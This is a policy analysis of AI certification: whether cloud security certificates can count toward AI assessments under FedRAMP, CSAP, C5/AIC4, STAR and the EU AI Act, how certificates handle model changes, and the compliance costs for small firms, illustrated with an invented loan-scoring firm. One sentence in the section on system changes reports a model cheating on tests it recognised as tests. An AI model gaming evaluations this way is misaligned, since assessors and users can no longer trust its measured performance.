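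FedRAMP grades services as low, moderate or high according to the damage a security failure could do. Under its older rules (Rev 5), the moderate grade requires several hundred controls. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that cost estimates ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, so a small company has no typical price to plan with.

The programme now issues authorisations much faster. It completed 49 in fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). FedRAMP (2025) counted 118 in fiscal 2025 by the end of July, and GSA (2025), the agency that runs it, counted 124 by late August. Much of the increase came from clearing old applications. Companies submitted only 69 Rev 5 packages in the ten months to July, so at least 45 of the 118 authorised services had applied in an earlier year. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP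 hits 500 authorized cloud services* reports that the total number of authorised services reached 502 in the first half of 2026, with 75 more in progress.

#### The 20x reform

FedRAMP (2025) made some of the strongest criticisms of its own old rules in a September 2025 review. It wrote that the rules had in effect forced companies to build special government versions of their services, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. It also called the demands for monitoring after authorisation unreasonable. A large supplier can maintain a second version, but doing so could occupy much of the team at a firm with 12 employees.

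The reform, called FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025. A company shows that it meets a set of "key security indicators", where possible with evidence that a computer can check. For example, a program could confirm every hour that all stored data is encrypted, instead of an auditor reading a written claim that it is. The first pilot produced four authorisations by July 2025, according to an August release from GSA (2025).

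In the second pilot, companies had to present their approach before FedRAMP admitted them. FedRAMP (2025) cited the proposal from Confluent, a data software company that had passed the first pilot, as a model for others. FedRAMP (2026) reports 14 qualifying submissions. It limited the first group to three companies, which received pilot authorisations on 6 March 2026, and six more companies had received them by 27 April. FedRAMP found that the indicators were easy to adapt to higher security grades and that companies could build the automated checks into their existing tools. It also found that some of its requirements had confused applicants. These companies had volunteered and competed for places, so the results are probably better than they would be for an average supplier.

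#### Priority for AI services

In August 2025, GSA gave certain AI services priority in the 20x pilot. According to MeriTalk, the services had to be suitable for large organisations, be in demand within the government, appear in a GSA purchasing catalogue and be able to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) reports that the federal chief information officers were also compiling a "top-tier list" of technology to review first.

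The first service on the AI list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. In its entry, FedRAMP cites guarantees that customers' data stays separate and protected, and demand from more than five large agencies. Priority services got extra help before submission and had no deadline. This may be a sensible way to get popular tools to agencies sooner, but a new supplier can hardly show such demand before it is allowed to sell.

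FedRAMP reviews priority AI services sooner, but it does not add a check of their answers. An agency that used an authorised chatbot to help decide on loans would still have to follow the minimum practices in the White House budget office's memo. US agencies therefore already approve cloud security and the quality of high-impact AI separately.

### Which requirements can the loan-scoring service inherit?

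An assessor can divide the requirements for the invented firm's service into three groups. Inherited controls, which are safeguards the service takes over from the cloud, meet the first group. Shared controls, for which the cloud operator and the firm each do part of the work, meet the second. The firm and its customers have to meet the remaining requirements themselves.

| Requirement | Source | What the cloud certificate can support | What the AI assessor still has to check |
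|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Inherited | The operator controls who enters the data centre and protects the equipment | The service really runs in a certified data centre |
| Encryption of stored data | Inherited | The cloud encrypts its disks and protects the keys | The firm uses this function and keeps no unprotected copies |
| Access | Shared | The operator limits what its own administrators can do | Who at the firm or the bank can read applications or change the instructions to the model |
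| Logging | Shared | The cloud records logins and stores the records safely | The log links each score to the input, the model version and the loan officer's decision |
| Incident response | Shared | The operator detects attacks and outages and informs its customers | The firm notices faulty scores, warns the bank and can switch to manual decisions |
| Accuracy | Never inherited | Nothing | The score predicts repayment on fresh loan records |
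| Fairness | Never inherited | Nothing | Error rates do not differ too much between groups of applicants |
| Explanation | Never inherited | Nothing | The bank can give a refused applicant the real reasons |
| Human oversight | Never inherited | Nothing | Loan officers can override the score, and sometimes do |

Even the inherited controls need a short check, which could go as follows:

1. The assessor reads the scope of the cloud certificate. A large operator offers many services in many places, and the certificate may leave out the database or region that the firm uses.
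2. The assessor checks the expiry date, the grade and any exceptions that the cloud's assessor noted.
3. The assessor matches each AI requirement to a control that the certificate covers. If the AI scheme wants the firm to encrypt data in transit and the certificate covers only stored data, half the requirement remains open.
4. The assessor inspects the firm's settings. A certified cloud may offer excellent encryption that the firm has switched off.

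If the laboratory runs its model on its own servers, each application leaves the certified cloud and the certificate no longer covers it, so the firm also needs evidence of the laboratory's security. Seo also advises companies that offer generative AI to make sure outside AI companies don't train their models on what users enter. This depends on the firm's contract and settings, so a certificate for the cloud's disks can't confirm it.

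#### Why the certificate says nothing about the score

A cloud stores and transmits good and bad scores in the same way. If the firm's software refuses every recent immigrant, the cloud operator can keep those refusals encrypted, backed up and safe from hackers, and so meet all its obligations. An assessor would not discover the problem by inspecting the cloud for longer.

The earlier example of 100 scoring services, 10 of them unsafe, shows the same point. If all 100 run on a certified cloud, 10% of the services on certified clouds are still unsafe. Evidence can only separate safe services from unsafe ones if it is more common in one group than the other. In a real market, careful firms might choose certified clouds more often, so the certificate could be a weak sign of a careful firm, but a careless firm could rent space on the same cloud within minutes.

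Faults in the cloud can still affect the AI service. An attacker who breaks into the cloud could change the firm's instructions to the model, and an outage would stop the scores. A trustworthy service therefore needs good infrastructure security, but that alone is not enough.

Korea applies the same logic within CSAP. Asia Economy's *SiseonAI Achieves CSAP Standard Certification for SEEU ON on Naver Cloud Platform* reports that a face-recognition product needed its own software certificate, although it runs on Naver's certified cloud. Because a product depends on the cloud beneath it, offering it on a second cloud can also create extra work. Venture Square's *Acornsoft's NHN Cloud-based "Cocktail Cloud Online" Obtains CSAP Certification* reports that Acornsoft, which sells a platform for running cloud software, got the platform certified on KT's cloud and then again on NHN's.

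### Three existing links between cloud and AI checks

#### Germany's C5 and AIC4

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes C5, a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services. In 2021, it added the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4), which builds on C5. An independent auditor first uses C5 to check the general security of the cloud service, then uses AIC4 to check robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. The auditor can report on the design of the safeguards at one date or on how well they worked over a period of months.

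This is close to the division in the table, because the AI audit starts from the security audit and adds what is missing. However, the AIC4 largely lets the provider define suitable performance targets, so, like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no fixed limit for the gap between groups. The catalogue also predates the spread of large language models and focuses on services that learn from training data, so it doesn't work very well for a firm that builds on a laboratory's finished model.

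#### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public register called STAR, in which cloud companies publish self-assessments or the results of outside audits. In 2025, it introduced STAR for AI. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire based on the association's AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 areas. The second level combines an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the company's management system with a questionnaire that an automated tool has scored.

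The matrix divides responsibility among the cloud operator, the model provider, the companies that build the service and the customer. That would help an assessor of the loan score work out whether the firm, the laboratory or the cloud operator should supply the evidence for each control. But even the second level doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the product.

#### Article 42 of the EU AI Act

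Article 42 gives a cybersecurity certificate direct legal effect. If a high-risk AI system has a certificate or statement of conformity under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme, authorities presume that it meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements. Three conditions limit this presumption:

- The certificate must be for the AI system. One for the cloud underneath doesn't qualify the loan score.
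- The scheme must come under the EU Cybersecurity Act, and the EU must have published a reference to it in its Official Journal. CSAP, FedRAMP, C5 and STAR don't qualify.
- The presumption extends only as far as the certificate covers the requirements. The AI Act mentions attacks that tamper with training data or use specially designed inputs to mislead a model, and a general security certificate may not deal with either.

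Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the presumption applies only to the cybersecurity requirements. Even if the invented firm obtained a suitable certificate for its whole service, it could use the certificate only for that part of the article.

The EU's first cybersecurity scheme, EUCC, covers products such as chips and smart cards. A proposed scheme for cloud services, EUCS, might have given AI providers a certificate to use as supporting evidence, but it was delayed by a long dispute over whether its strictest grade should exclude companies under foreign control. Like the Korean argument about control systems abroad, this dispute mixed security with industrial policy.

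Article 42 is narrow, but its wording is a good model for rules on reusing certificates. It specifies the requirement a certificate can satisfy and limits the effect to what the certificate covers. Korea's AI Basic Act has no comparable rule for CSAP. A Korean public body buying a cloud-based AI service is supposed to favour suppliers with a cloud certificate under one law and suppliers with an AI certificate under another, but neither certificate replaces the other.

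### What reuse saves and what it risks

Counting a cloud certificate saves a limited amount of money, because most of the work in an AI assessment concerns the AI. Suppose an assessment of the loan score costs €60,000, of which €15,000 is for security. If the cloud certificate covers two-thirds of the security work, the firm saves €10,000, or about 17% of the total. One hundred such firms on the same cloud would save €1 million, and the cloud operator wouldn't have to answer the same questions 100 times. A firm may save little time, though, if the assessor would have done the security work while waiting for loan records.

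Reusing a cloud certificate also carries over any mistakes in it. If the cloud's assessor overlooked a weak lock or a badly protected key, all 100 AI certificates rely on the same error. Part of the €1 million saved by avoiding 100 separate checks at €10,000 each could pay for a joint test of the cloud. A €100,000 test would use a tenth of that saving and could go much deeper than the separate checks, which would mostly repeat one another.

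Korea has reason to worry about the quality of its security certificates. *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a plan by the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), criticises existing checks as one-off and static. It counts 1,887 security incidents in 2024 and 2,383 in 2025, including major ones at the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT and the retailer Coupang. The increase doesn't prove that certificates failed, since attackers may have tried more often.

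In April 2026, the government announced an overhaul of the ISMS scheme. Yulchon's *ISMS/ISMS-P Reform in Korea* (2026) describes a move from occasional document checks to continuous monitoring. Shin & Kim list specific changes, including live demonstrations, simulated attacks, stricter standards for telecoms companies and data centres, and the power to withdraw certificates. An AI assessor should therefore look at how recent a security certificate is and how the security assessor tested the controls. The automated evidence in FedRAMP 20x could help because it can show whether encryption is on today, not only whether it was on last year.

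#### Dependence on a few clouds

If an AI certificate is cheaper or quicker on a certified cloud, firms have a reason to choose one of a small number of operators, which concentrates risk. On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at a government data centre in the Korean city of Daejeon and shut down all 709 government systems there. Full recovery took 95 days, according to the 국가인공지능전략위원회. This was not a commercial cloud, but a fire in a cloud region could also stop many services at once if they have no backup elsewhere.

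If two loan-scoring suppliers run on the same cloud, a bank comparing them may wrongly think that one could serve as a fallback for the other. An assessor could ask each supplier how it would keep working without that cloud. For loan scoring, the answer might be to make decisions manually for a few days, which would annoy applicants but probably do little lasting damage. An AI that helps run a hospital or a power grid would need a tested backup on separate infrastructure.

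Dependence also weakens a small firm's bargaining position. If moving to another cloud would require new evidence for every inherited control, the invented firm can't easily leave when the operator raises its prices. A certification scheme could reduce this problem by accepting equivalent evidence from different cloud certificates, including foreign ones, and rechecking only what the move changes. It should also let a firm on an uncertified cloud prove the same controls directly, even if that costs more. Otherwise the AI certificate would become an entry barrier for cloud companies too.

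#### The false comfort of a badge

Sellers have an incentive to let customers think a security certificate covers more than it does. A vice president of SiseonAI, which makes the face-recognition product on Naver's cloud, said the certificate officially recognised the product's "high level of security and safety". "Safety" may only be a loose translation, but a customer could take it to mean that the product rarely mistakes one face for another. Hwawoo's list of control areas does not include that kind of accuracy.

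KT Cloud made a more careful claim about its AI platform. Asia Economy's *KT Cloud Enters Public AI Market with CSAP-Certified AI Platform* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that the certificate would let public bodies use generative AI "without security concerns". This is still too strong, since certified services can have security faults, but it is at least about security, which is what the certificate covers. An official who uses the platform to check who qualifies for a benefit would need separate evidence that its answers are correct.

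An AI certificate can prevent some of this confusion by listing the inherited controls separately, with the name and expiry date of the cloud certificate that covers them. The loan-scoring firm could still advertise a certified cloud, but a bank that read the AI certificate would see whether anybody had tested the score.

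## What happens to a certificate when the system changes?

An AI certificate describes a service as it was when the assessor tested it. A certified kettle stays much the same until its manufacturer redesigns it, but the hypothetical loan-scoring service could behave differently within weeks, for several reasons:

- The firm refits the formula that converts the model's answers into scores, using newer loan records.
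- The applicants change, for example because the bank opens branches in new districts.
- Somebody at the firm edits the instructions to the model. One extra sentence could affect every score.
- The laboratory replaces the model underneath.

The firm has the least control over the last of these, and even a minor version update can change how a model behaves. In the experiment on test recognition, one line about a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but barely affected Fable 5.1.

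A service can also get worse because of an update to another system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, because its developer tested it with the old ratings.

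### Substantial modification in EU law

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes its intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the changed system counts as a new one.

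Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after launch are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. The loan score doesn't learn by itself, but the general definition of a substantial change also excludes planned changes, so the firm can include next year's refit in its first assessment.

CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment takes more work but allows more changes later. A careful assessor would refuse a plan that allowed "any better model", because it would permit almost anything. For loan scoring, however, the law doesn't require an outside assessor, so the firm itself decides whether a change is substantial and, if it is, repeats its own assessment.

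The Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to product rules, lets a manufacturer reassess a changed product without repeating tests of anything the change did not affect.

The line between a routine update and a substantial modification is vague, and in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines. CERRE, whose series has support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

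A customer can trigger the rule too. If the bank adapted the loan score to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a new high-risk system. The firm would have to give the bank documentation, a description of known faults and access for testing.

### Three changes to the loan score

#### A corrected threshold

Suppose the assessor tested the service with a recommended cut-off of 600 points, but a programming error later raised it to 620. If 4% of 100,000 yearly applicants score between the two, the error could turn away 4,000 people a year. Correcting it restores the service that the assessor tested, so the firm should do this at once, without waiting for permission, and keep a record. Each month of delay could add about 333 refusals.

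CERRE notes that choosing a new cut-off can alter a system's risks even if the code and training data stay the same. But the individual scores don't change, so the assessor can recalculate each group's error rates from the old test results, which could take an afternoon. A reassessment is necessary only if the new cut-off lies outside the range that the first assessment covered.

#### A new year's data

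When the firm refits its formula on the latest loans, most scores change slightly. The firm doesn't need a reassessment if the original plan specified the kind of data, the method and the acceptable results, and tests on fresh records show that the new version stays within those limits.

Changes should be measured against the version the assessor tested, not the previous year's version. Suppose the rule allows the error rate for people with short credit histories to rise by one percentage point at each annual refit. The rate could then go from 10% to 15% in five years without any refit breaking the rule. With a fixed maximum of 11%, the second refit would break the rule if it took the rate to 12%.

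#### A new underlying model

A new model can change every score, and nobody can infer its errors from the old model's. The assessor should therefore repeat the tests of accuracy, differences between groups, robustness and resistance to planted instructions. The firm's complaint procedure and data centre security don't need a new check if they haven't changed.

If these tests account for €40,000 of a €60,000 assessment and the laboratory replaces its model twice a year, the firm would pay €80,000 a year, or 8% of its revenue. The firm can reduce this cost by staying on the old model for as long as the laboratory offers it. To keep its income during the reassessment, it can also run both models on the same applications for a month while only the old one's scores count, unless the laboratory switches off the old model first.

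Replacing the model could also end the exemption for systems already on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, limits that exemption to systems whose design hasn't changed. If the firm launches in early 2027 and changes models in 2028, it will probably have to do the full conformity assessment then.

### When is it still the same system?

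*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, a paper by Andrea Ferrario from May 2026, proposes a more general test. A changed system is still the same if three things have stayed the same:

1. its function, such as estimating whether an applicant will repay
2. its "trustworthiness profile", the list of requirements it has to meet for that use
3. its "trustworthiness level", a grade that combines how well it meets them

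The grade has a few broad steps, such as high, medium and low. A small dip in accuracy within "high" changes nothing, but a fall to "medium" is a reason to consider a reassessment. By this test, the loan score is still the same system after the corrected threshold or a good refit. It might also be the same system with a new model, but the firm would have to measure its level first, so the test doesn't save the firm any work.

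The steps would prevent a false alarm at every small fluctuation. The combined grade is riskier, because Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one quality may be tolerable if the others stay high. A loan score that became more accurate could then keep its grade even if it also became less fair to immigrants. A separate minimum for each group's results would prevent this. Ferrario leaves the weights to each field and wants providers to disclose and justify them. The paper is a conceptual proposal, and nobody has yet shown that different assessors would give the same grade.

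Ferrario also considers it practically impossible to anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative AI. Planning ahead can therefore reduce the number of reassessments but not eliminate them.

### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

The United States has a more formal process for approving changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, allowing manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission.

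The FDA's guidance for AI devices, final since December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
2. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and which results it must achieve.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

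The device must keep its intended use. If a retrained version fails the protocol's tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before section 515C existed, along with a plan for future modifications. Outsiders can't easily tell how well such plans work, because manufacturers record later changes in their own quality files instead of in a new submission. The number of authorised plans indicates how popular they are with manufacturers but doesn't measure the quality of the updates.

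The European Commission proposed a similar system for medical devices in December 2025. Notified bodies would distinguish between changes that need no prior notification, changes that need no prior approval and changes that need approval, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025). A manufacturer could agree on a change control plan with its notified body. *Europe Legislates More Formal Notified Body Processes and Timelines* (Crawford and Loh, 2026) describes a separate regulation that gives the notified body 30 days to approve a substantial change or demand more assessment.

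A loan-scoring plan could easily cover a range of cut-offs and the yearly refit. It could not describe a model the laboratory hasn't built yet, but it could set the tests and pass marks for any replacement, so the firm and the assessor don't have to negotiate them each time.

### Keeping a certificate true

A plan only helps if somebody notices when the service departs from it. There are three main ways to find out:

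| Method | What it finds best | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic surveillance audits | Neglected procedures; a live service that no longer matches its file | Up to a year, if the audit is annual | Faults that come and go between visits |
| Continuous automated evidence | A changed model, unstable scores, a new mix of applicants | Minutes to days | Anything for which nobody wrote a check |
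| Incident reports | Failures that visibly hurt somebody | Until after the harm | Harm that the victims can't recognise |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires auditors of medical devices to take samples and verify that they match the technical documentation. An auditor of the loan score could likewise compare the live model version and instructions with those in the file.

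Automated evidence, which FedRAMP 20x already uses for cloud security, is much faster. The firm could send the same 300 stored applications to its service every night and compare the scores. If an unannounced model change affected 1% of scores, the comparison would catch it about 95% of the time. At one cent per application, a year of these checks would cost about €1,100. The firm would have to allow for some random variation, since a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

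Incident reports are the weakest method for loan scoring. Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the worst cases, such as deaths. A breach of the law protecting fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so a discriminatory score could qualify. But a refused applicant sees only one decision, which makes discrimination hard to notice. Harm in a hospital or a power grid is often more visible, so reports are more useful there.

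Article 72 of the AI Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after launch by actively and systematically collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for loan scoring begin. The most useful data are the repayment records, which belong to the bank, so the firm should secure access to them by contract. Its contract with the laboratory should require advance notice of model changes, because CERRE finds that the Act contains few rules on how companies in the chain must notify each other.

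For the loan score, nightly checks and a yearly audit with new repayment records would work well together. The checks detect changes to the service, and the audit can show whether an unchanged service has become less accurate.

The EU's medical device proposal goes further. According to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*, certificates would generally have no expiry date, but periodic reviews and audits would continue. This seems reasonable if the reviews are strict. With a fixed expiry date, somebody at least has to look again, though under *Article 44* of the AI Act that date can be up to four years away for the uses in Annex III and five for AI in regulated products. A laboratory could replace its model several times in that period.

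### Suspension and withdrawal

Under Article 44, a notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. Suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid, while withdrawal ends it. The notified body must give its reasons, and the provider can appeal.

This rule doesn't apply to the loan score, which has no certificate from a notified body. A national market surveillance authority can instead order the firm to correct its service or take it off the market. If the firm also held a voluntary certificate, the contract could name the triggers for suspension:

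- a new underlying model without the agreed tests
- an error rate above the certified limit for any group
- a month without monitoring data
- a refusal to give the assessor access

A restriction is often better than a full suspension. If the score has become unreliable only for people with short credit histories, loan officers can decide those cases by hand while the service continues for everyone else. Suspending the whole service for a month could cost the firm about €83,000 in revenue.

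Several parties must be told when something goes wrong:

- If the firm finds that its service breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges it to inform the banks that use it. If there is also a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the authority and any notified body that issued a certificate.
- A bank that sees such a risk must stop using the service and tell the firm and the authority.
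- A notified body must report every suspension or withdrawal to the authority that supervises it, under the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*.
- The European AI Office receives the serious incident reports for some systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

None of these rules requires anybody to tell the refused applicants. A certification scheme could require the firm to use its logs to find the decisions made since the fault began, and require the bank to review them.

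A certifier can also lose its designation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, the certificates it issued can remain valid for a time if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk, and if another notified body takes responsibility for them and completes its assessment within 12 months.

### Is monitoring too expensive for a small firm?

Continuous monitoring can cost a small firm more than a single audit. If monitoring software costs €30,000 to build and €20,000 a year to run, including staff time, the total over three years is €90,000, compared with €60,000 for one assessment. A company with a hundred times the revenue might pay little more for the same software.

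However, monitoring can replace some of the checks before launch. In the earlier example, lowering the tested failure limit from 1% to 0.1% cost about €60,000, including half a month's delay. The firm could instead start with one bank and 500 applications a month, and have a loan officer review every refusal. Even if 1% of applications failed, there would be at most ten failures in two months, and the officer would probably catch many of them. If the regulator accepted this in place of the extra tests, the net cost of monitoring would fall to €30,000 over three years.

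The exchange works only for faults that show up quickly and that somebody can still correct, such as a decision that changes after a harmless rewording. The assessor still needs data on refused applicants before launch, because the exchange doesn't work for wrongful refusals that the officer also misses. For a system that controls a power grid, even one failure may be unacceptable.

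## Does certification keep smaller firms out?

Certification probably keeps some smaller firms out of a market, but nobody has measured this for high-impact AI. The EU's duties for loan scoring don't apply until December 2027, and Korea is deferring most enforcement. The evidence so far consists of cost estimates, surveys from before the rules applied, and studies of other products such as phone apps and medical devices. It concerns four burdens: fees and staff time, delay, uncertainty about whether the rules cover a product, and having to repeat the same work for different customers and countries.

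### What the burdens cost the loan-scoring firm

Suppose the hypothetical firm finds an assessor who charges €40,000, somewhat less than in the earlier examples. The fee is 4% of the firm's yearly revenue, but would be 0.04% for a company with a hundred times the revenue. Staff time costs almost as much. The firm spends €12,500 a month per employee, so one person working on the file for three months costs €37,500.

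A long delay is much more expensive than the assessor's fee. In the earlier example, six months without any income cost the firm €900,000, more than 22 times as much. With €750,000 in the bank, it would run out of money after five months. A large company would also lose sales, but it could pay the team from other income or give it other work. The loan-scoring firm would face such a wait only if banks insisted on a certificate or lawmakers began to require one.

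Firms can't look up what uncertainty about the rules will cost them. The loan-scoring firm knows that the rules cover it, but a Korean start-up that sells software for insurance pricing has to guess whether they do. If it prepares for rules that turn out not to apply, it wastes the money. If it doesn't prepare and the rules do apply, it may have to stop selling while it catches up. Investors may put their money elsewhere until the ministry decides.

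Repeated paperwork can add up even when each task is small. If ten banks each send the firm their own questionnaire and each takes 40 hours to answer, that is 400 hours of work. At the firm's total spending of about €78 per working hour, the questionnaires cost around €31,000 a year. A large supplier also has to answer one per bank, but its contracts are probably bigger. Selling in a second country requires another classification and set of documents, and public customers may also want a cloud certificate.

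### Where the EU's cost figures come from

Most of the figures in the debate about the EU AI Act go back to one study for the European Commission. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the costs before the Commission had published its draft law. They calculated the cost of meeting the requirements as follows:

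1. They assumed a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.
2. They listed the tasks for each of five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Standard tables from Germany's statistical office gave them a time for each task.
3. The tasks came to 343 hours a year. At €32 an hour, that is €10,977.
4. They added €18,300 for data, security tests and a fifth of an employee's time. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost.
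5. They subtracted work that companies would do anyway, which left €18,629, or 11%.

The last step is the least certain, because the researchers assumed without measurement that companies could avoid up to half of the cost. Experts at the study's workshop also thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The same 343 hours would cost about €27,000 at the invented firm's rate of €78 an hour, which covers everything it spends.

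An outside examination would add €23,000, or €16,800 if the AI is part of a product that a notified body already has to assess. The €23,000 covers 150 hours of paperwork at the company and 49 hours of work by the notified body, including 19 hours of testing. This is a light check compared with the earlier example of €10 tests, where ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% cost about €30,000 for the tests alone. Experts also told the researchers that notified bodies rarely, if ever, examine software in this way, partly because they fear the legal consequences of missing a fault.

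#### The cost of a quality management system

The much larger cost figures in the debate are for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, even of providers that assess their own products. Renda and colleagues took their estimates mainly from Koen Cobbaert, an expert on health software at Philips, whose example was a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of the 11 workshop participants who responded thought these estimates were the most realistic.

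Without an existing system, that company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get its first product assessed, then €71,400 a year. For smaller companies, the researchers treated about half of the one-off costs as fixed and let the rest shrink with the number of employees. Their formula for the first year is

cost = *F* + *V* × employees / 100

where the fixed part *F* is about €167,000 to €236,000 and the variable part *V* about €97,000 to €166,000. The last row of this table applies the formula to the invented firm.

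| Employees | Cost in the first year | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 12 | €179,000–256,000 | €14,900–21,300 |

The hypothetical firm would spend 18% to 26% of its yearly revenue on compliance. This estimate is probably too high for a loan-scoring system under the final law. It includes €62,400 for a full-time employee to oversee the system, whom a team of 12 would be unlikely to hire, and roughly €47,000 to €68,000 for outside audits and reviews that internal control doesn't require. Without these items, the cost would be €69,000 to €125,000, although someone on the team would still have to oversee the system.

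The study excludes the cost of outside legal advice, which small companies are more likely to need. It also does not estimate the cost of entering the market late, although it calls this a major opportunity cost. For the invented firm, six months without income would cost more than twice the highest figure in the table. *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a report published by the UK government, criticises the study's approach more generally. A total for compliance costs does not show whether small companies suffer more than large ones, how much of the cost companies pass on to customers, or whether the rules make customers more willing to trust AI.

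### The dispute with the Center for Data Innovation

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, used the study to attack the draft law. Its report, summarised in ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), put the law's cost to the European economy at more than €30 billion by 2025, and the cost to a small business at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, the research institute that had led the study, replied in September that these figures were misleading.

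CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggests that the center multiplied all AI investment by 17%. This is probably right, because the study's higher forecast for investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31 billion. But the Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and many companies already do part of the work. With both corrections, the same forecast gives €2.4 billion.

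The 10% is a guess. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* describes a survey of over 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms in the EU, which suggested that a third or more of AI systems could be high-risk. At one third, the €2.4 billion would rise to about €8 billion. However, the survey was done before the EU adopted the law, and start-ups may build more high-risk systems than other companies. About half of the start-ups expected costs of €160,000 to €330,000, and 19% expected more. About 16% were considering drastic steps such as giving up AI development, though they may not follow through.

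For a single company, the dispute is about quality management. CEPS thinks the center added the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to a year's maintenance of €71,400. It objects that only a company without a quality management system pays the full amount, and that later products cost less. Both points are correct, but the sum is reasonable for the first year, and the study gives the same total for a company with 100 employees. The center was wrong to apply it to a smaller business, which Tech Monitor describes as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, because the study's maximum for a company with 50 employees is €319,000.

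Ben Mueller, who wrote the center's report, defended counting the quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, Commission staff replied that most companies that make AI already have one, so including it would be "misleading". This is a poor argument about market entry, though it may describe the average company fairly, because new companies are the most likely to lack such a system, and the invented firm would have to build one from nothing.

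The Commission's own draft figures were far lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 per application for initial compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The verification figure matches a single item in the study, the fee for a notified body to review one product's documents, so the two sides were quoting different parts of the same calculation.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft in December 2020. Among other faults, the draft did not make clear whether fixed costs could shut smaller companies out. In the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the board approved a revised version but found that it neither clearly justified its cost levels nor gave their sources. The board found it hard to judge whether the costs would be prohibitive for small companies or newcomers.

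#### How the figures live on

Politicians and trade associations still use these numbers, and often make them less accurate. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, assumed that an average small or medium-sized company has €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin, and concluded that the €400,000 cost would reduce its profit by 40%. But €10 million is the EU's upper limit for a "small" company and far above the average. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), 94% of the EU's small and medium-sized companies are microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees. Most of the cost would also fall in the first year only.

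DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (March 2026) puts the initial cost for a small or medium-sized company at €319,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. The trade association attributes the €319,000 to the Commission, but it is the study's highest figure for 50 employees and already includes a year of running costs. The statement also cites €600,000 from a 2025 study for the German AI Association. More than €200,000 of that is for external certification, which the Act doesn't require for a loan-scoring firm.

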